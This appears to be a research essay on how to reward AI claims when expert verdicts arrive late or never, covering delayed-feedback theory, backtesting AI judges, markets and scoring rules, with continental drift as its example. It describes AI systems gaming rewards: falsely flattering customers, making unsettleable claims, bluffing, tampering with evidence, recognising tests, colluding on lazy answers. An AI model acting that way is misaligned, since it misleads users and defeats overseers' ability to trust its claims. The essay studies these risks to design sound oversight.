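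When customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the advice's usefulness fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When Liang and colleagues showed customers a simulated outcome before asking for the rating, satisfaction and usefulness both rose, and the assistant correctly said that none of the televisions had 8K. This is good evidence for waiting until the outcome is known, but the experiment had the right answer in a table from the beginning, which an overseer waiting on an expert dispute would not have.

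When verdicts are rare, a penalty large enough to deter false claims can also deter claims that are probably true. Suppose that a convincing claim earns a model 1 point immediately, and the overseer imposes a penalty if experts refute the claim while the model is still in use. If the chance of a verdict in that time is 2%, a false claim gains points on average unless the penalty is at least 50 points. But with a 50-point penalty, a claim that is 95% likely to be true and certain to be checked loses 1.5 points on average, so the model would score higher by making claims that nobody will ever settle.

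The logarithmic reward in *Future-as-Label* could create the same incentive if the model chose its own questions. Any forecast short of certainty scores below zero, so if unresolved claims score zero, a claim that never resolves scores higher than even a good forecast that does resolve. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by choosing the questions themselves.

This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that a capable model might deliberately tamper with the evidence to influence a reward that people decide later. A longer wait gives it more time to do so. Rewarding forecasts of the verdict, or judging the arguments while the dispute is still open, would at least shorten the wait.

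### The theory of delayed feedback

Computer scientists have studied how much delayed feedback worsens the performance of a program that learns as it goes. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) give the example of web advertising, where a program has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. They measure the program's performance by its regret, which is the total reward that the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus what the program earned.

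In a stable setting, the outcomes follow the same probabilities throughout and do not depend on what the program does. An old result is therefore as informative as a new one, so a delay mainly makes the program start learning late. The delay increases the program's regret by an amount that grows with *G*, the largest number of answers missing at any one time.

In an adversarial setting, the outcomes can follow any pattern, as if an opponent had chosen them. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of an ordinary learning program. Each copy waits for the answer to its last prediction before making another, and any new question goes to a copy that is free. If the program's regret over *n* predictions without delay is at most *f*(*n*), the copies together have an expected regret of at most

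(*G* + 1) · *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1)).

Suppose *f*(*n*) is √*n* and there are 10,000 predictions, each of which has two options and earns between 0 and 1. Without delay, the regret is at most 100. If up to 99 answers are missing at a time, the limit rises to 199 in the stable setting. In the adversarial setting it rises to 1,000, because there are 100 copies, each of which learns from only 100 predictions and can have a regret of up to 10.

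These limits are guarantees, and a program may do better than they require. Theorists have proved that no method can improve on them by much, but only for cases where the program also learns what its other options would have earned. They have continued this work in papers such as *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) and *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), which concerns tasks where each action affects the situation that follows.

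An overseer of AI claims is probably closer to the adversarial setting, because training changes what the model claims in response to what the overseer rewards. But even the adversarial guarantee depends on conditions that fail here. Joulani and colleagues assume that delays do not depend on the predictions, but if a model learns to make claims nobody can settle, the delays depend on what it claims. Their limit for random delays also requires a finite average delay, and when experts abandon a third of all disputes, the average is infinite. Of the 6,000 claims recorded over five years, about 5,460 would have no verdict. With the same *f*(*n*), the adversarial guarantee would only limit regret to at most about 5,720 out of a possible 6,000.

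The theory also assumes a single learner throughout, whereas a developer keeps replacing its models. Regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, so a learner can have low regret and still do badly if the questions change so much that every fixed strategy does badly. Regret is also a running total, so later successes can make up for earlier losses. That is reasonable for advertisements, but if an overseer wrongly approves a dangerous model, there may be no later rounds in which to recover.

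## Can past disputes be used to test AI judges?

An overseer who can't wait for today's disputes to end can test an AI judge on disputes that have already been resolved. The overseer gives the judge only what people knew at some past date, asks how likely one side is to be right, and compares the answer with the later verdict. The test takes minutes, even if the dispute lasted fifty years. If the judge does well on many such disputes, the overseer has some reason to trust it on open ones.

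Investors test trading strategies on old prices in the same way and call it backtesting. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, turned the idea into a protocol for systems that propose research questions, and most of it carries over to judges. The overseer chooses the disputes, ideally from a list compiled at the time, and picks a date when both sides had made their case but neither had won. Everything published up to that date goes into one collection and everything later into another. The overseer takes each side's best evidence from the earlier collection, removes any hint of the outcome, and fixes the wording of the claim before looking at the later collection. Mao considers this last rule the most important, because the wording otherwise drifts towards what the evaluator knows about the future. The judge then states a probability, and the overseer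 scores it, for example with the logarithmic reward from *Future-as-Label*.

The judge can also see the evidence one piece at a time, as in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), and give a new probability after each piece. If the probability moves from *p* to *q*, the weight the judge gave that piece is

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) − log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

On this scale, moving from 20% to 50% counts as much as moving from 50% to 80%. The weights show which evidence changed the judge's estimate. If they are all close to zero, the judge may have had the answer before it read the evidence.

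### Judges that remember the answer

Nearly every current language model has learned from its training data that continents move, so it could recall the outcome of that dispute instead of weighing the evidence. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of how much a model's answers depend on recognizing the episode. Researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model five episodes, three from history and two invented. For each, it had to identify which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time when the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary one. Guessing would give 50%. Only relativity stayed at 100%, because its formula makes it recognizable without the names.

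The researchers concluded that the model was recalling rather than judging. That is probably true of the historical episodes, but accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the invented ones, which the model could not have remembered. Arbitrary names may make a problem harder to think about. Renaming is therefore a poor remedy, because it can fail to disguise a famous case and can also lower the accuracy of a judge that isn't relying on memory.

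Telling a model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Overseers can't rely on spotting when a model uses that knowledge, either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes searching a model's written reasoning for facts from after the forecast date, but warns that the model may have used such facts even if the search finds none. Larger models also memorise more, so the problem grows as judges become more capable.

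An easy check is to rerun the test without the evidence. If the judge scores just as well, the test is measuring the judge's memory.

### Questions settled after training

The surest remedy is to use only questions whose answers came after the model's training data ended. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hindcast* with questions from the betting site Polymarket. They let each model read only Reddit posts from before a chosen date, then compared its forecast with the outcome and with the market's price on that date. The price is a useful comparison because it is a human forecast made before the outcome was known. Reading the posts helped most models when people on Reddit had discussed the event itself, but made forecasts worse when the posts contained only speculation.

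Scientific disputes settle too slowly to supply many such questions. Under the invented rates used earlier, only about 39 of 1,000 open disputes would settle in the year after a model's training ended. A few would be very informative. For example, an overseer could still ask a model trained before October 2026 about the exponent of matrix multiplication, on which many experts were wrong.

Mao has also frozen 200 research questions, dated 17 August 2026, to score against papers published from 2027 to 2030. No model can have been trained on those papers yet, but scoring has to wait until they are published, and backtesting was supposed to avoid that delay.

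### Models trained only on old text

Another remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before the verdict. A team at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models whose training text stops at dates between 1913 and 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar Polish models, gives the size of its training text as 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In *History LLMs*, the Zurich team writes that such models could help reconstruct what people of a period believed. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a larger model, TypewriterLM, and a test of 2,344 events to check what it has learned and whether that includes anything from after its cutoff. ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, would suit more recent disputes.

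Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as one would expect if the model had no information about events after its training period. But the model does contain some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions, and a single modern preface to Wegener's book could spoil a test on continental drift.

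These models are also weak. When Levine and colleagues showed talkie examples of computer programs and asked for new ones, it managed only single lines or small changes to the examples. Its best result was a program that decoded a simple cipher, which it wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus in the encoding program. Bad scans are part of the cause. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on machine-read pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Some automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

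*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they gave each possible answer, but commercial models did better when they had to write an answer. An overseer should therefore probably trust a historical model's probabilities more than its written answers.

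None of these projects appears to have published a test on scientific disputes. Even a good result would be weak evidence about the modern judges an overseer would want to use. For now, the strong models were trained on text that contains the answers to most famous disputes, and models trained without that text are too weak to be much use as judges.

### Predicting the results of studies

Researchers have much more data on a related task, predicting how a study will turn out. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published BrainBench, a test based on recent neuroscience abstracts. Each abstract came in two versions, the original and one with altered results. Language models picked the original 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. A model's pick was the version whose text was more predictable to it, and the researchers found no sign that the models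 had memorised the abstracts.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair had appeared after the model's training data ended. GPT-4.1 was right on 52% of 1,585 pairs, and on 77% after the team trained it on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. The team describes the models without this extra training as no better than random guessing. That understates their performance a little, because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the ideas in both orders, and flipping a coin each time would succeed on only a quarter of the pairs.

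On 45 pairs from language research, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and a majority vote of five experts got 22 right (48.9%). With so few pairs, luck could explain much of the gap. The gain from training is more impressive, and suggests that past verdicts can be used to improve a judge as well as test it.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether models could predict the size of an effect. Models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, and five leading models predicted the new score before anyone ran the change. Excluding failures left 269 changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of them. Its *R*² was 0.49, which means that its predictions and the results shared about half of their variation.

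Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When the true change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But this is not a fault in itself, because anyone with incomplete information should predict something less than the extremes. To check calibration, one should instead start from the prediction and ask how large the actual change was on average. The slope of that line is *R*² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

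0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8.

The actual changes were therefore about 80% as large as Opus 5.5 predicted and about 60% as large as predicted by Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models. By this measure the models were somewhat overconfident, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which covers more than 2,600 records of AI experiments, reports that giving a model earlier results from the same setting also improved its predictions, raising their rank correlation with the outcomes by 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect ordering.

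Other researchers have replayed the history of a single problem. In a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, each record comes with its code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave AI agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled in 2025, even with detailed hints, but by April 2026 AI agents had been credited with four recent records in the contest. Replaying the contest mainly tests whether an agent can make an improvement work. To test judgement, one could show a model several proposed changes and ask which became the next record.

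All these tasks are easier to score than disputes. Someone could run each experiment and see the result, but many disputes last because the experiments people can run don't settle them.

### Where the labels come from

A test on past disputes can include only settled ones, which are probably easier, so an AI judge that scores well may do worse on disputes that are still open. There may also be no later papers to check a claim against. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), an AI system proposed scientific laws based on published papers, and only 16% of those laws had any directly relevant later papers.

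Even when later papers exist, people may disagree about what they show. Mao asked two people to decide independently whether later research had answered each question and what had become of its premise. Their agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading AI models agreed with each other at 0.60, so checking the labels only by comparing models would have made them look much more reliable than the human comparison suggests.

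Reference works can supply cleaner labels, but they may be out of date. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases. Of the 305 claims about which molecules carry signals between cells, 121 were in a database's 2020 release, but its curators later rejected them. An overseer who took labels from that release would have marked all 121 correct. The team deliberately looked for rejected entries, so 121 out of 305 is not the database's error rate.

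Ai and colleagues also found that the evidence file strongly affects a judge's verdicts. On 406 of the claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the label 60% of the time after reading one abstract chosen by an expert, but only 52% of the time after reading five found by a search. When the evidence was thin, the model too often called a claim refuted. A judge may therefore fail a historical test because of a badly prepared evidence file.

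Hindsight can also distort which evidence goes into the file, because histories of a dispute tend to emphasize the evidence that turned out to matter and leave out the winners' mistakes. A file on continental drift taken from a modern textbook would include the matching fossils but might omit Wegener's claim that Greenland was moving by more than ten metres a year. The judge would then see a stronger case than anyone saw at the time. Selecting papers by a fixed rule from the earlier collection reduces this bias, though the papers that libraries kept and scanned may themselves be a biased sample.

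### Right answers for wrong reasons

A judge can also back the winning side for bad reasons. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) gave AI agents a physics simulation and asked whether the arrival times of light at a detector could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In seven of 28 runs, the agent reached a result that its own data supported but defended it with an explanation that was wrong or went beyond what it had tested.

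Three of the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper first flash than muons. They measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, which at ten metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. But the electron events contained about eight times as much light, and a few late arrivals stretched them out, so nearly all the other light fell into the first quarter. In the first nanosecond, 37% of the muon light arrived, compared with 17% of the electron light. At 25 metres, the difference the agents had found disappeared.

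Eulig's remedy is to turn the explanation into a prediction about conditions the agent did not use, then test that prediction. This caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required already knowing a better measure. The sample is small and comes from one simulation, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Eulig also warns that passing the check does not prove an explanation right.

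When using a past dispute, the overseer can ask for separate probabilities for the conclusion and the mechanism. Grading the reasoning without knowing the outcome can also help. In *Apodex Discovery*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) score the record of how an AI system worked on a problem without telling the grader whether its answer was correct. This is harder to do for continental drift, because every grader already knows which side won.

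### Continental drift in 1930

A fair file for 1930 would contain the matching coasts, the shared fossils and the marks of ancient ice on one side, and Jeffreys's calculation on the other. It should also include the main objection to sunken land bridges, which is that continental rock is lighter than the rock under the oceans and should not sink into it. In the late 1920s the geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents. His full paper appeared only in 1931, so a strict 1930 cut-off would exclude the best answer to Jeffreys.

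Suppose the judge begins at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, because few such sweeping proposals turn out to be right. Say the geological evidence is twelve times as likely if the continents moved, and the lack of a strong enough force is half as likely. The odds become

1/9 × 12 × 1/2 = 2/3,

which is a probability of 40%. These numbers are invented, and a sensible judge could have ended anywhere between about 20% and 60%. With the evidence of 1930, it is hard to justify either 5% or 95%.

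The table gives the logarithmic score for continental drift, and the average over many similar disputes if 40% of the claims turn out to be true:

| Judge | Probability given | Score on continental drift | Average over many disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the American majority | 5% | −3.00 | −1.23 |
| Weighs the evidence carefully | 40% | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
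| Always sides with the outsider | 95% | −0.05 | −1.82 |

On this one dispute, the careful judge scores worse than one that always assigns 50%, and much worse than one that backs every outsider. Over many disputes the careful judge scores best, but its lead over the 50% judge is small enough that detecting it reliably would take about 390 disputes. Fewer would be needed if the evidence often justified probabilities further from 50%. A judge that had memorized the outcomes would score about −0.05 on every dispute, which no judge could achieve without knowing the outcomes.

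For Wegener's separate claim that continents plough through the ocean floor, a reasonable probability in 1930 was perhaps 3%, which would now score −0.03. A judge that gave drift 95% because it believed in that mechanism would lose on the mechanism claim what it gained on drift.

Researchers could run this test today on talkie, a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. But that text is mostly English, and continental drift had more support in mainland Europe than in America, so the model's answers may reflect the American view as well as the evidence.

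The choice of disputes could bias the test more than any of this. If outsiders were right in nine out of ten of the disputes on the list, the judge that always backs them would average −0.35, better than the careful judge's −0.88, so training on that list would teach a judge to side with outsiders. Few people now remember John Joly's theory that heat from radioactivity periodically melts the rock beneath the continents, because it was wrong, but a list drawn up in 1930 would have included it too.

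## Can forecasts of the verdict be rewarded before it arrives?

An inventor can profit from a promising idea before the product sells, because investors who expect it to sell will pay for a share of the company now. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has suggested using this feature of markets to train AI systems. A developer would train one model to make good forecasts, then reward other models for ideas that move those forecasts. Alfred Wegener died in 1930, almost four decades before the verdict that the continents had moved. Under such a scheme, he could have been rewarded as soon as his fossil evidence raised a good forecaster's estimate that he was right.

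### Market making between two models

Hubinger described an earlier version, which uses two models and a person, in *AI safety via market making*. The first model, the forecaster, predicts what probability the person will give to some claim at the end of the process. The second, the adversary, writes an argument meant to push the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The forecaster then predicts again, given the argument, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a probability. Training rewards the forecaster for coming close to this probability, and the adversary for how far each argument moved the forecast. After training, the developer keeps the forecaster and discards the adversary.

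The name comes from an analogy with trading. A trader who buys at a price of 0.50 and then makes an argument that raises the probability to 0.80 can expect a profit of 60%. If the price doesn't move even though traders could profit from moving it, it probably already reflects every argument they could make. Likewise, a stable forecast should reflect what the person would think after hearing all the arguments, including those nobody has made yet.

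This works only if the adversary tries to maximise the reward for its current argument and ignores the rewards for later ones, a property Hubinger calls myopia. Otherwise it could move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9, rebut itself to move it back to 0.5, and collect a reward for 0.8 of movement. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) extends market making to groups of language models that trade on a shared probability, and suggests hiding past rounds from them to prevent long-term scheming.

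The larger problem is that the forecaster learns to predict an opinion. Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones. He would let the adversary question earlier copies of itself, so that it can earn a reward by exposing its own lies. A commenter on the proposal also doubted that it could handle long chains of reasoning. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and each argument may state the sum of only two. In a debate, the judge can trace the disputed part of the sum to a single pair in about ten steps, whereas in market making the person needs about a thousand steps to work out the total from the arguments.

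Hubinger later suggested replacing the person's final opinion with the eventual outcome. The developer then needs to reward forecasts in a way that is hard to game.

### Paying for an improvement

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. Someone who believes a claim is 80% likely would average 0.68 under this rule by saying 80%, but 0.80 by saying 100%. Under the logarithmic reward in *Future-as-Label*, which is proper, the same person would average −0.50 by saying 80% and −0.93 by saying 99%.

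In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson turned scoring rules into a kind of market. Forecasters take turns, and each receives the difference between their own score and the previous forecaster's. With the logarithmic rule, someone who moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*₁ receives

ln(*q*₁ / *q*₀) if the claim proves true, and

ln((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)) if it proves false.

Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the claim proves true and loses 0.92 if it proves false. On average, the forecaster gains 0.19 if the real chance is 80%, but loses money if it is below 66%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing. The payments add up to the score of the last forecast minus that of the first, which limits the sponsor's total cost. If the first forecast is 0.5, the sponsor pays at most ln 2, or 0.69, however many people take part.

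These payments still arrive with the verdict, but a trader can sell earlier. Someone who pays 50 cents for a contract worth $1 if the claim proves true can sell it for 80 cents once others are convinced, and the buyer then waits for the verdict. A developer could imitate this by giving an AI system the expected reward of 0.19 as soon as a trusted forecaster moves from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward is then only as accurate as the forecaster, and a system that learns to fool the forecaster will collect it too. Long waits also distort prices in real markets. At 5% interest, $1 in twenty years is worth 38 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of a claim has little reason to pay more.

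### When the question becomes void

If questions about dropped concepts such as phlogiston are voided, forecasters earn money only when a verdict arrives. They then do best to report the probability that the claim is true *if it gets a verdict*.

Suppose that 70 out of 100 similar claims are true, and that true claims get a verdict 20% of the time and false ones 60%. Experts will confirm 14 claims and refute 18, so the best-scoring forecast is 14/32, or 44%, not 70%. For the claim about honest successors, which people can refute but never confirm, the best-scoring forecast is 0%, however good the training method is.

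*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a related problem. If a firm asks a consultant how likely it is to go bankrupt and will pay only at the end of the quarter, the consultant earns the most by saying 0%, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

Markets on a policy's effects can also mislead when they pay out only if a government adopts the policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so forecasters may correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe that masks save lives.

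Void questions also affect which claims an AI system would choose to make. Under the reward in *Future-as-Label*, a void question scored better than a good forecast. Hanson's rule fixes this, because a real improvement to the forecast earns something on average and a void question earns nothing. But the chance of a void also reduces the expected penalty for bluffing. Suppose a system thinks a claim is 50% likely but moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. It will lose 0.22 on average if the question is certain to get a verdict, but only 0.02 if there is a 90% chance that it becomes void. A reward of more than 0.02 for sounding confident would outweigh that, and if researchers are sure to drop the concept, the system loses nothing by bluffing.

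One partial remedy is to ask a second question with a deadline, such as whether experts will have settled the dispute by 2036. This question can be answered "no", so it is much less likely to become void, and the overseer can give less reward for claims that probably won't get a verdict. Careful wording also helps. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, examined old long-range forecasts and found that many were too imprecise to judge. It also warns that reliable data for checking a forecast may no longer exist when the forecast comes due.

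### Paying without an outcome

Other methods compare forecasters with one another, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. The simplest rewards two people when their answers match. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label the same photograph. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell it from other lynxes. This is a serious flaw for an overseer, because rewarding matches teaches an AI system to hide what it knows that the experts don't.

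Reciprocal scoring is meant to reduce this problem by using groups of skilled forecasters. Each person predicts the median forecast of another group, and earns more the closer they come. Karger and colleagues argue that good forecasters will expect the others to research the question properly, and so will do the same. Private knowledge should matter less in large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who finds it can expect to score better by taking it into account.

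They tested a version of this with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who predicted ten quantities, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. A second group, under reciprocal scoring, competed to match the predictions of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The third entered a lottery. The median error on the main measure, where lower is better, was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which also covered people's stated uncertainty, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61).

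That result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy. As Lehmann points out, participants could assume that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes, so the exercise was still tied to real outcomes. It did not test what happens when two groups have only each other to predict.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, or do no work and say zero. Either way, no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer. One forecaster known to be conscientious would be enough to draw the others to the careful answer. But copies of a single AI model might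 all choose the lazy answer without communicating, because they would reason alike.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the market's own last forecast in place of the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts, and after each one there is a small chance that the market closes. If the last forecast is *r*, someone who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*₁ receives

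*r* · ln(*q*₁ / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) · ln((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)).

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.33 if the market closes at 0.9 and loses 0.50 if it closes at 0.3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because they could influence the final forecast too easily. Each earlier forecaster is followed by enough others for new evidence to outweigh that forecaster's influence.

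Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each forecaster earns the most by being honest if everyone else is honest. Copying the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters have less reason to be lazy than in the pandemic example. But the proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The researchers also acknowledge another stable outcome, which they consider less plausible, in which everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no.

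Independence is the hardest requirement to meet in an expert dispute. In 1935, a self-resolving market on the human chromosome number would almost certainly have favoured 48, and anyone who moved the forecast towards 46, the correct number, would have lost money. Cell biologists had learned from the same count, so a later forecaster would have increased confidence without adding much information.

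Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any yet. In one experiment, players who earned more when their reports matched in certain ways soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less truthful than players on a fixed fee. In another project, psychologists traded on whether published studies would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices, and no participant objected. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the replications. But the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their bets, so this is weak evidence of how they would have traded without that expectation.

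### Checking a few claims at random

An overseer who can check some claims thoroughly doesn't need to check them all. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the chance of a check is small, as long as it is above zero. With 1,000 claims, the overseer could draw ten at random, resolve them however much work that takes, and multiply their scores by 100. On average, each claim would score the same as if the overseer had checked every one.

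This avoids the bias of void questions because the draw does not depend on whether a claim is true. But the overseer has to resolve every claim drawn, even those that are hard to resolve. For a conceptual claim, an expensive check might mean months of work by a panel of experts, and the score would then reward agreement with that panel. That is probably better than rewarding agreement with a crowd, but the panel can still be wrong.

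Real outcomes might also keep forecasters honest under the other methods. If even a few questions get a real answer, forecasters who have agreed on a convenient falsehood will sometimes lose points. Suppose a model gains 0.1 points on each unchecked question by saying what the others expect, and loses 2 points whenever a real outcome exposes it. Honesty then scores higher on average once outcomes arrive for about 5% of the questions.

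This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that the model can't distinguish questions that will get an answer from those that won't. A question about next month's oil price is easy to tell apart from one about the honesty of future models, so a model could learn to give accurate answers to the first kind and agreeable answers to the second. Checking a few randomly chosen conceptual claims would therefore be more useful than checking thousands of oil price forecasts.

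### Short-term measures of a long-term effect

Sometimes part of the answer arrives early. The overseer can then use a stand-in signal, something measurable now, in place of the later verdict. Economists and medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome.

In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and colleagues described how to combine several of them into a "surrogate index". A researcher starts with older data that contain both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, and calculates the average long-term outcome, *h*(*s*), for people with short-term results *s*. In a new experiment, the estimated long-term effect is then

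average of *h*(*s*) in the treated group − average of *h*(*s*) in the control group.

For a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

Short-term measures can stand in for a long-term outcome only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through those measures, and if the relation between the two is the same in the old data as in the new experiment. A heart trial from around 1990 shows how badly the first assumption can fail. Patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs were also affecting the heart in a way that measuring irregular beats did not detect.

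A model's deception score today is a natural surrogate for the honesty of its successors, but it could fail in the same way if a training method lowered the score by teaching models to recognise tests. To calculate *h*(*s*), researchers would also need data from many earlier models whose long-term honesty they already knew, and they lack that data.

A method called choice-matching uses a similar link between questions. In Lehmann's example, someone who forecasts how much of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100 also forecasts whether a company will reach some fusion milestone by 2030. The 2030 result helps determine the reward for both answers. The method depends on people believing that the two outcomes are closely connected. A trial in Warsaw paired support for solar panels with spending on reforestation, but only 54% of those surveyed expected the two to rise together, and 25%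 expected the opposite. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk showed that good near-term questions are hard to find for AI as well.

### Forecasts over decades

A market in verdicts is useful only if somebody can forecast them better than chance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide the best long-range evidence in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, they asked a total of 47 forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked which borders would change. By 2022 they could score all the answers.

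The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score for forecasting every case with the same probability, the final observed frequency, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
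| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base rate. They had given an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did declare itself a nuclear power, and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than other forecasters, and everyone's advantage over the base rate had shrunk to about 12%.

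Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It had only 15 nuclear specialists across the two years, and all the positive cases came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The team also deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The study does show that some forecasts can be informative after 25 years, which some sceptics had thought impossible. But it gives little reason to expect the same of disputes about AI, where almost everything changes quickly.

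AI forecasters have no record over such long periods. The questions in *Future-as-Label*, for example, resolved within weeks. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves questions automatically. It is meant to produce more varied questions than earlier systems, which relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices. This automation will provide more feedback on short-range forecasts, but ten-year questions will still take ten years to resolve. Developers can check sooner whether a model's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another, though not whether they are accurate. Researchers could already score 25-year forecasts from a historical model such as talkie, though such models are still weak.

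In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for questions about human survival. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead. At the invented rates used earlier, an overseer who could forecast reliably over five years would still be unable to check the forecasts against a real outcome for about five claims in six.

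## Can arguments be judged while the dispute is still open?

In 1930 nobody could say for certain whether the continents had moved, but a careful geologist could already have judged the arguments. Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents. This was a very good argument against Wegener's mechanism but a weaker one against the claim that the continents had moved, since some other force might have moved them. Matching fossils on different continents were good evidence that the continents had once been connected. An overseer who rewarded both arguments in 1930 would not have needed to revise either judgment in 1968.

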